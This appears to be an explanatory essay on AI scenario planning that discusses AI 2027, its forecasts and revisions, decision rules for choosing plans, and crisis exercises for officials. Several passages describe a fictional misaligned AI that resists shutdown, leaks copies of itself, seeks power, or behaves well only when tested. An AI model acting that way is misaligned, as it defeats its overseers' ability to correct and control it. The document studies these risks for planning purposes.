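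The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. On its *About Us* page, the project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Such bounties are a cheap way to get criticism from people the authors don't know.

### The forecasts behind the story

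The authors published five supporting forecasts with the scenario.

| Forecast | Question | Use in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | How much computing power will each company and country have? | Sets the size of training runs and the number of AI workers |
| Security | Who could steal a company's models? | Makes the Chinese theft plausible |
| AI goals | What will advanced systems try to achieve? | Supplies the aims of the misaligned AI |
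| Timelines | When will AI automate programming? | Mostly explains a date the authors had already chosen |
| Takeoff | How long from there to superintelligence? | Sets the spacing of the milestones in 2027 |

Forecasts constrain a story by ruling out convenient plot turns. The compute forecast estimated that China had only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, which limits what its leading company can achieve without government support. In the story, China therefore pools its companies' chips and researchers in one project and steals OpenBrain's model. The theft has to fit the security forecast, in which OpenBrain can keep out criminal gangs by mid-2026 but not a determined state. The compute forecast also limits how much work the AI can do. According to the AI Futures Project's notes, OpenBrain can use 6 percent of its computing power to run about 200,000 copies of one system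 at 30 times human speed.

The forecast of AI goals shows how uncertain some of these inputs are. The authors wrote down several hypotheses and based the story on the one they thought most likely, in which the AI values for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and resources. Lifland recalls giving that hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

The timelines and takeoff forecasts had less influence because they came late. Dean had done much of the compute work early, and the authors could adjust its numbers without changing the plot. But moving the story to 2028, or making the takeoff twice as slow, would have meant rewriting most of it. By publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves itself) had moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that they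 kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change".

A team starting a similar project should settle the forecasts that determine the story's dates before drafting. It could also count months from a milestone, such as the automation of programming, instead of using calendar dates. That would make the timeline easier to shift, though figures for chips and spending would still need adjusting.

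### What the detail adds

In a scenario grid, an analyst can write "AGI within five years, binding treaty" in one cell without explaining how it happens. An analyst who writes the same future month by month has to decide who proposes the treaty, why the other side trusts the proposal, and how inspectors check data centres before the next model is ready. This can show the analyst which steps they can't explain believably.

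This happened with the slowdown ending. The authors tried for a while to write a version in which solving alignment took much longer than two or three months. They couldn't make the geopolitics realistic, because OpenBrain's lead over China was too short and they found no believable way to get both countries to stop. In the published version, a few months are enough, and Lifland agreed with AXRP's interviewer that humanity is luckier in it than it should expect to be. The failed drafts suggest that a plan for a long pause needs diplomatic work well before the crisis. This evidence is fairly weak, because diplomats might be able to negotiate a treaty that three authors couldn't imagine.

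Numbers let readers catch mistakes. AI 2027 gives 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4 and 10²⁸ for a model OpenBrain will soon be able to train, and calls the second figure a thousand times the first, when it is 500 times. The error doesn't affect the plot, but readers could not have found it if the scenario had used a phrase like "vastly more computing power" instead.

A story can also reach a large audience. The project counted almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks.

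### The arithmetic of a long story

Each step added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely to happen. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. With a 90 percent chance per step, it would be about 35 percent, and with twenty steps at 80 percent, about 1 percent. Readers tend to judge a more detailed scenario as more likely, because a vivid chain of causes feels more plausible than a bare claim about the outcome.

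Many of the details in *AI 2027* don't matter to its conclusion. For example, *AI 2027* names the type of contract through which the American defence department pays OpenBrain, with a note that the authors are not at all confident about it. If this detail is wrong, nothing else in the story changes. The multiplication of probabilities should include only the steps on which the ending depends, such as the automation of AI research and the failure of alignment. An author can list these steps with a probability for each, so that a reader who disagrees can put in different numbers.

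A story's improbability is also a poor argument against its ending, because other stories may end the same way. Three mutually exclusive ten-step stories, each with an 11 percent chance, would together give their shared ending a 32 percent chance. Lifland makes a similar point about the race ending. The authors think that once everyone defers to misaligned AI, disaster will follow by one route or another, and the biological weapon is only an example.

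Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a realistic story either. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. An author who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more such events, although critics would then have picked out each one as far-fetched.

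### How readers took 2027 for a median

The year in the title was the authors' *mode*, the year they thought most likely. Readers often took it for their *median*, the date by which they gave it a 50 percent chance. The two can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 50 percent over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 25 percent.

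When AI 2027 was published, its authors' median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035, which they mentioned in a footnote were later than the date in the story. Alexander's launch post suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". But the foreword called it the authors' "best guess", and most people see the date in the title before the footnote. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a paragraph to the foreword to explain the difference.

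Newspapers still got it wrong. When the project released a new forecasting model that December, several outlets, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, compared its output with the old mode and reported a long delay. Some also attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians that should have been compared:

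| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Even Sarma and colleagues, who cite this clarification, describe Kokotajlo as moving his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. They add that the difference matters little in practice to decision-makers, but three years matter a great deal to some of them, such as those running a fellowship programme that needs two years to train its first researchers.

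The authors could have avoided much of the trouble by putting the range of their medians next to the title. A team that expects press coverage should do this from the start and publish the same statistic each time it revises a forecast.

### Criticism and revisions

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, disagreed with the scenario's pace from the beginning. It expected superhuman coders, the first big milestone, to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected (FutureSearch, 2025). A story can show only one of these views, although the supplement could include both.

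Outside critics concentrated on the timelines model. One version extended the trend in *time horizons*, the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The result depends heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. All the doublings together take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within five years, whether it starts at one minute or at one week. With a constant doubling time, the horizon never becomes infinite. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that people disagree strongly about the shape of this curve, and that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding.

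The authors responded to criticism. Lifland had never fully trusted the model, and in April 2025 expected superhuman coders in 2030, while the model's two versions gave 2027 and 2028. In July, Lifland's median estimate for AGI moved back two years, partly because of corrections to the model. In December the team replaced it with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the team now expected AI to help less with AI research before that point.

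Later evidence pointed to faster progress. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the autumn METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They had underestimated how much AI helps AI research, after lowering their estimate of that effect in December 2025.

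That update, published on 10 November 2026, reports that all its authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather do its research with that AI and no human researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. Their probabilities that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

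The main dispute is now about what happens after AI research is automated. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured only the speed of AI research. Many people with later forecasts already accepted that AI might automate that research. They doubt that superintelligence would quickly follow, because AI may also need data from other fields that takes time to collect. This is a good objection, and it also applies to the original story, which goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. METR's evidence makes the first half of that story more likely but gives much less support to the second half.

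Informed people still disagree widely about when AI will surpass human experts, though less than they did. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives it about 20 percent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. His *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

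### Changing an assumption

A finished scenario can serve as a baseline for others, in which the author changes one assumption, keeps the rest, and works out how the story changes. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, but by early 2026 several real companies were competing closely for the lead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two American competitors only one month behind.

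The plot changes a good deal. The two competitors merge after a whistleblower reveals OpenBrain's safety problems. Their AI, Elara-3, helps test Agent-4 and grows confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. The government can order Agent-4 shut down because the country would still have a leading system. But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and it later leaks itself worldwide and offers its services to dozens of governments.

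As a test of competition, the story is hard to interpret, because its author made a second large change. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down successfully, while here the AI resists. The shutdown order plausibly follows from having competitors, and the leak follows from the resistance, but much of what comes later depends on both. Separating them would take four stories:

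| | Agent-4 accepts shutdown | Agent-4 resists |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant company | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Not written |
| Several close competitors | Not written | January 2026 follow-up |

The smaller changes are that alignment is slightly easier, the American government is somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion matters more. The project discloses all of these changes. It kept the 2027 date to avoid changing too much at once, and expects that events would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035.

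The follow-up is about 6,000 words, short enough that a team could also write the two missing stories, perhaps in outline and only from the point where they diverge. Someone commissioning a variant should ask for a single change and a list of everything else the author had to alter to make it work.

### How a scenario can change what it describes

A forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, because people who read it may act on it. Sarma and colleagues call this *reflexivity*. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up development, while pessimistic ones can discourage investment or make officials complacent. Their historical example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the rate of progress in computer chips and then became the basis for the industry's planning. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every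 company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted rate.

A published scenario can also prevent what it describes, and its authors have little control over which effect it has. An official who reads in *AI 2027* that China steals an American model might decide to protect the models better, to seek a treaty, or to race harder. The authors deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events won't happen, but they did hope to influence some decisions. In the story, OpenBrain lets its AI reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read, instead of text. Alexander hoped that real researchers considering the same step would remember that it doomed humanity in *AI 2027*.

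The scenario's documented effects so far are mostly access and attention for its authors. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff, have taken part in the project's exercises. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. None of this shows that the scenario led a company to drop a risky design or a government to change a policy.

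Reflexivity also makes a scenario harder to score. If governments slowed AI down because *AI 2027* alarmed them, its race ending would look like a bad prediction even though it had been a useful warning. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its future forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. A successful slowdown would then no longer count against those forecasts, but nobody could check whether they had been right.

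The authors now also openly recommend a course of action. Their November update calls for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing of frontier development, followed by an international agreement. Their predictions may be just as honest as before, but readers who want to rely on them should compare them with forecasts from people who don't share that aim. Authors who want to influence decisions can make their effect easier to trace by writing down, when they publish, which decisions they hope to change and what they expect people to do without the scenario.

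## Testing plans against scenarios and setting priorities

A planner turns scenarios into a list of work by scoring each candidate plan, such as a treaty proposal, a research programme or a new government office, in every scenario. If a plan is useful only in a particular future, the planner also needs to know what would show that this future is coming and how early the work has to start. The planner then lists which work to begin now, which to prepare but hold back, who should do it, and what would change the list.

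Scenarios used to test a policy should not already include that policy. If a scenario already has a good safety regulator, a proposal to create one will look pointless. For this reason, the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British Government Office for Science published in June 2026, contain no policy interventions.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A funder can pay for one of three plans: quick safety fixes to existing AI systems (A), a permanent government team that tests AI systems (B), or a long programme of basic alignment research (C). The funder scores each plan in three scenarios that differ in when AGI arrives.

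| Plan | Scenario 1: within 5 years | Scenario 2: in 5 to 20 years | Scenario 3: later or never | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick fixes | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B: testing team | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C: basic research | 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

The most familiar rule is to choose the highest *expected value*. The funder multiplies each payoff by the probability of its scenario and adds the results. Suppose one adviser gives the scenarios probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent:

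- A: 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.3
- B: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.0
- C: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.0

A second adviser assigns probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent to the three scenarios. With these probabilities, A scores 4.3, B still scores 5.0, and C scores 5.6. The advisers agree on every payoff and on the probability of scenario 3, but the first recommends A and the second recommends C.

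Two other rules don't require probabilities. *Maximin* picks the plan with the best worst case, which is B. It is very cautious and would still pick B if A scored 800 in scenario 1.

*Minimax regret* picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a plan scores below the best plan for the scenario that occurs. In scenario 1 the best plan is A, with 8, so B has a regret of 3 and C a regret of 7. In scenario 2 the best is C, with 9, so A has a regret of 6 and B of 4. In scenario 3 the best is B, and A has a regret of 3 and C of 1. B's largest regret is 4, compared with 6 for A and 7 for C, so this rule also picks B. It suits officials who expect a later inquiry into what they could have done instead.

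But a plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose we add a plan D that scores 12 in scenario 1 and 0 in every other scenario. B's largest regret rises from 4 to 7, while A's stays at 6, so the rule now picks A although nothing about A or B has changed. Anyone who can add an extreme option to the list can influence which plan is chosen.

B is safer, but its expected value is 0.3 points lower than A's under the first adviser's probabilities and 0.6 points lower than C's under the second adviser's. A funder who doesn't know which adviser to believe may well consider that a small loss in return for B's safety.

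Splitting the money evenly between A and C might be better still. If payoffs were proportional to spending, they would be 4.5, 6 and 3, and the largest regret would be 3.5, lower than B's. Real payoffs are rarely proportional. Half of a monitoring system for a treaty may be worth nothing, while the first million spent on a neglected research question may achieve more than the second.

### Which forecast to pay for

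The advisers' disagreement is about scenario 1. Keep scenario 3 at 20 percent and write p for the probability of scenario 1. The expected values are then:

- A: 2.8 + 5p
- B: 5
- C: 8 − 8p

C is best when p is below 37.5 percent, B when it is between 37.5 and 44 percent, and A when it is above 44 percent. The advisers' estimates of 30 and 50 percent are on either side of B's range, so a better estimate of p could change the decision.

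The funder can compare this with other forecasts it might buy by considering a perfect forecaster who reveals whether one chosen scenario will happen. Suppose the funder asks about scenario 1, which has a 50 percent chance under the first adviser's probabilities. If the answer is yes, the funder picks A and gets 8. If it is no, scenarios 2 and 3 have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and the funder picks C, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7. The funder can therefore expect 7.5 with the forecast, which is 2.2 more than the 5.3 it can expect without it.

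| What the forecaster reveals | Gain with the first adviser's probabilities | Gain with the second adviser's |
|---|---|---|
| Whether scenario 1 happens | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Whether scenario 2 happens | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Whether scenario 3 happens | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Which of the three happens | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Knowing whether scenario 1 will happen is worth nearly as much as knowing which scenario will happen. Once the funder knows that AGI won't arrive within five years, learning whether it will take 15 years or 40 adds only about 0.4 with the first adviser's probabilities and 0.3 with the second's. Real forecasters make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits on what a forecast is worth, but they are still a good guide to which question to ask first.

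### Plans for every future and plans for one

A *no-regret action* is worth taking in every scenario considered. Suppose each plan in the example costs the equivalent of 4 points. B then has a net gain of 1 point in every scenario, while A has a net loss in scenarios 2 and 3 and C has one in scenario 1, so B is the only no-regret action. The name is a little misleading, because a no-regret action only has to be better than doing nothing. B still has a regret of 3 in scenario 1 and 4 in scenario 2.

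The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues separates policies that are robust across AGI timelines from those that make sense only on some. For governments, the robust investments include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI comes soon, and waiting to see how jobs change before helping workers only if it comes later. Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers state their timeline assumptions openly and plan when to revisit them.

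Actions on the robust list are less robust than they look if they take a long time to complete. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of these preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. If the testing team in the example needs three years to hire its staff, its payoff in scenario 1 might be 2 instead of 5. Its largest regret would then be 6, the same as A's. A planner should therefore give every no-regret action a completion date and start with those that would be ready even in the earliest scenario.

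### Backcasting and scenario scrutiny

A payoff table gives a plan a score without showing whether anyone could carry it out. Planners can check this by *backcasting*, which means working back from the outcome, one step at a time, to something that someone could start now. Suppose an international pause has to begin in January 2029, inspectors need a year to install their equipment, and engineers need two years to develop it. Development would have had to begin by January 2026. Since that date has passed, the planner must shorten a step or give the plan a much lower score in that scenario.

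The AI Futures Project did something similar when it wrote a scenario to go with its policy recommendations for the American government. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could code better than any human. While writing this, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the project published in October 2025, reports that this also changed the writers' current policy priorities.

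The post recommends the practice for any AI policy. An advocate tries to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next. It describes six weaknesses that this can expose:

- *Applause lights*: someone calls for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" but can't describe how it would work.
- *Bad analogies*: a government plans to retrain workers, as it did after earlier automation, although AGI could also do their new jobs.
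- *Unexamined consequences*: a strategy to beat China to AGI doesn't cover what the winner does next.
- *Optimistic assumptions*: a treaty's author forgets that its members will probably look for ways to break out.
- *Inconsistencies*: a pause depends on verification technology that nobody has built.
- *Missing what's important*: a liability law does nothing for a company that must either run a possibly misaligned AI or fall behind a rival two months away.

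One way to find unfounded optimism in a scenario is to ask whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. One reader objected that governments often act out of pride or whim, citing tariffs and export controls. The objection is fair, and an easy remedy is to write a second version of the scenario in which a leader acts foolishly.

The verification story is good evidence that writing a scenario can change its authors' minds, but weaker evidence that scenarios uncover problems nobody knew about. Five months earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had asked in an agenda how governments could monitor computing power to check that nobody was violating a halt.

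Passing the test also proves little, since a skilled writer can make a poor plan work on paper. The AI Futures Project compares the scenario to the blueprints a builder submits with a bid. The client needs to see them, but they aren't enough to win the contract. For a modest policy, it suggests imagining a future in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how far that future had to depart from the most likely one. A one-page scenario is enough to start.

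### Signposts and triggers

Some plans should wait until a particular future looks more likely. The planner chooses *signposts* for these plans, which are observable events that show which scenario the world is moving towards. A *trigger* is a signpost with a planned response, such as a budget review.

A good signpost is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. The second adviser gives the three scenarios probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent and recommends C. Suppose the chance that AI completes a difficult project by the end of next year is 80 percent in scenario 1, 30 percent in scenario 2 and 10 percent in scenario 3. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.41. If AI completes the project by then, the probability of scenario 1 rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.41, or about 59 percent. A is then worth about 5.9 and C about 4.1, so the adviser should switch to A. An event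 that is equally likely in all three scenarios would not change the probabilities, however much attention it got. The signpost must also appear early enough for the funder to carry out A.

Sarma and colleagues match the type of signpost to the type of policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, before companies release them. Help for workers can respond to job losses and falling wages, but governments need years to build the programmes, so they have to start before the losses appear. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

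The review gives two examples of concrete triggers. One is AI systems demonstrating that they can complete software engineering projects lasting several weeks on their own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happens, planners should revise the assumptions behind their scenarios with later dates. The review advises against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because people dispute the significance of a threshold when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Planners can follow both pieces of advice by committing in advance to meet when a trigger occurs and choosing the response at that meeting.

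#### Has AI met RAND's two triggers?

Whether AI has met the first trigger depends on what evidence planners require. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of its Claude model ran an open-ended safety research project from start to finish, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If one such project is enough, planners can reasonably treat the trigger as met.

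If the trigger requires reliable work on ordinary projects, it has probably not been met. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 was likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate research projects lasting several weeks, although METR's tests were too easy to find the model's limit. Later models are better, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six models the research group Epoch AI tested on its own staff's tasks met the standard it expects of employees.

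The time horizon, the best-known measure, could not have settled the matter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that readings above 16 hours of human work, only two working days, are unreliable. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

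The second trigger is harder to check because nobody publishes the share of AI research that AI has automated. The closest public figure is the share of code that AI writes. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts that share well above half at Anthropic, but also reports the company's warning that lines of code overstate productivity. Research also includes choosing what to study and judging the results, and models are weaker at both. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

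We can't work out the share from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, either. A company would double its speed if AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest as before, or if AI made people twice as fast at everything without fully automating any task. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis.

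Still, RAND tied these triggers only to a reassessment, and the evidence is easily strong enough to justify one. Anyone still working from scenarios written in early 2026 should now review those with late dates.

#### A trigger in practice

Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it is to tell when AI has crossed a threshold. The policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed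 its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Part of the dispute was about a very small difference. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) recounts that METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator. Outsiders can't check the evidence because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

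A planning group can avoid some of this by writing down who will take the measurement, from what data and how often. It can use a range instead of a single number, for example by agreeing to meet if any credible estimate of the speed-up is above 1.5. It should also decide what to do if the data doesn't arrive, such as treating a missed deadline for publishing a measurement as a trigger.

### Two research agendas

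*AI Clarity*, a 2024 agenda from Convergence Analysis, aims to find strategies that work across many futures. The researchers planned to collect published scenarios and generate more by combining parameters. They would then gather proposed strategies for AI safety and governance, evaluate them across the scenarios, and recommend those that best reduce existential risk across all plausible scenarios. They also planned to look for *intervention points*, moments when an action could greatly change the chance of a catastrophe.

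By April 2024 the group had published posts on why to use scenarios, on timelines and on the role of agency in AI risk, and was writing two more, on short timelines and on theories of victory. All of these posts explore scenarios, and the group had yet to evaluate strategies. This often happens to teams, because there is always another scenario to describe. A simple precaution is to score three or four plans against a rough set of scenarios in the first month, then improve the scenarios that make the plans hardest to score.

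MIRI's Technical Governance Team chose differently. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and list about 400 research questions under them. They rate the level of four risks in each scenario:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Off Switch and Halt*: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
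| *US National Project*: the American government races to build superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| *Light-Touch*: private companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| *Threat of Sabotage*: rival states hold each other back by threatening their AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

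This table resembles a payoff table, but each scenario is mostly a choice of policy, so the ratings compare worlds in which governments have already made that choice. They don't account for how likely governments are to make it. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the Off Switch, but the difficulty doesn't affect its four ratings. The table supports the view that a halt would be the safest of the four outcomes, but whether a researcher should spend the next year working toward one also depends on how much that work would raise the chance of a halt.

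The agenda is very useful as a list of work to be done. Codes mark questions that suit government staff or AI developers, questions that nobody can tackle yet, and questions still too vague to be a project. Stars mark the questions the authors think are especially important, and a separate table matches 19 of these to the scenarios in which an answer would help. Answers to only about a third of the 19 would help in all four scenarios. These questions cover topics such as trends in the computing power that frontier systems need, security for companies' algorithmic secrets, and plans for responding to an AI emergency. A funder who otherwise disagrees with MIRI could start with these questions.

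### Invented payoffs and missing futures

The payoffs are guesses, and small changes in them can change which plan is best. With the first adviser's probabilities, lowering A's payoff in scenario 1 from 8 to 7 cuts A's expected value from 5.3 to 4.8, and B becomes the best plan.

Several people should therefore score the plans separately before they compare answers. If the scores for one cell range from 2 to 9, the group should discuss the disagreement before calculating anything. It can then calculate the results with the highest and lowest scores to see whether the choice of plan changes. Defining a unit, such as the percentage-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe, also helps, since people can argue about that more easily than about "8 out of 10".

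Words such as "high" and "low" avoid false precision but are hard to combine, so MIRI's ratings are more useful separately. If someone converted them to 1, 2 and 3 and added them up, the US National Project and Light-Touch would tie at 10. That would treat one step in the risk of misuse as equal to one step in the risk of losing control, even though Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon.

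Missing scenarios are a bigger problem than wrong scores, because no recalculation will reveal them. The three scenarios in the worked example differ only in timing, so the example shows only that B is robust to uncertainty about dates. If AI development moved into a secret military project, the testing team might have no access and achieve nothing.

A planner can look for a future that the existing scenarios leave out by asking what would make the favoured plan fail. The AI Futures Project suggests "what if" questions. What if the head of an AI company secretly wants to be a dictator? What if progress is slow enough for China to build its own chip supply chain? For the testing team's plan, the question might be what happens if models learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Any case in which the plan would fail is a candidate for the next scenario, which is usually better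 written by someone other than the plan's owner.

### The case for betting on one scenario

Barnett and Scher concentrate on the Off Switch and Halt because they think every other scenario carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. On that view, making a national race slightly safer achieves little, and a plan that does moderately well in every scenario wastes effort on those that would probably end in catastrophe anyway. Their choice depends on their belief that alignment may take decades. A researcher who expects alignment to be only moderately hard would see much more value in work on the other three scenarios.

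The bet is also less risky than it first appears. Governments could build an off switch without agreeing to use it, and the same monitoring would help prevent misuse by terrorists and others. The agenda also covers the US National Project at length, which it rates as fairly likely. However, the off switch has drawbacks in other scenarios, and the agenda acknowledges some risk that a government would abuse it for authoritarian ends.

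A more general argument supports concentrating on one scenario, even an unlikely one. The value of a project depends on the probability of a scenario multiplied by the difference the project would make in it. Consider two projects that each help in only one scenario. The first would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points in a scenario with a 10 percent chance, which reduces overall risk by 0.5 points. The second would cut the risk by half a point in a scenario with a 60 percent chance, which reduces overall risk by only 0.3 points. People often use this argument for working on short timelines, where there is little time and few others will have prepared.

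Sarma and colleagues warn that rules written in haste can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage useful research. These harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the discoveries that didn't happen.

How far to specialise in one future should depend on who is planning. A research group of six people can reasonably work on one future if other groups cover the rest, and will probably do better work as a result. A funder who supports ten such groups should check that they haven't all chosen the same one. A national government has the least freedom to bet on one future, because nobody else will protect its citizens in the futures it ignores. Anyone who does bet should write down the belief the choice depends on and the evidence that would change their mind. For MIRI's team, that evidence might be a method that reliably shows what goals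 an AI system has.

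## Running a two-hour crisis exercise for officials

A payoff table helps officials who have time to choose a plan before they need it, but RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI expects that they often won't. The centre thinks American policy will probably develop more through crises than through rules made in advance, because the effects of AGI could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. It therefore runs Day After AGI exercises, in which a group spends two hours advising the President on a fictional AI crisis.

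*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that RAND wants to learn from its crisis exercises which questions the players struggle to answer, which capabilities they wish the government had, and which *playbooks* (response plans written before a crisis) they wish someone had prepared. RAND publishes the answers in *after-action reports*, accounts of what happened in an exercise and what follows from it. Each report covers one scenario, and all of them share a main title, which is the name of the platform RAND uses for the series.

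### The two hours

An exercise has 10 to 16 players, a facilitator, an expert who gives the briefings, and a notetaker. The players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that prepares security decisions for the American President. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the committee and can therefore ask a quiet player, such as the Treasury Secretary, for an opinion without interrupting the story.

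Smith and colleagues give the order of events but no timetable. This is one workable way to divide the time:

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The facilitator opens the meeting, assigns roles and explains the rules |
| 10–20 | The expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions |
| 20–55 | Turn 1: the players discuss objectives, options and consequences, then make a recommendation |
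| 55–65 | The expert describes how the crisis has changed |
| 65–95 | Turn 2: the players discuss the new situation and make a second recommendation |
| 95–105 | The players look back at their first decisions |
| 105–120 | Backcasting: the players consider what someone could have done before the crisis |

This leaves 65 minutes for the two main discussions, which gives 13 players five minutes each. With 20 players, each would get just over three minutes, and some would probably say almost nothing.

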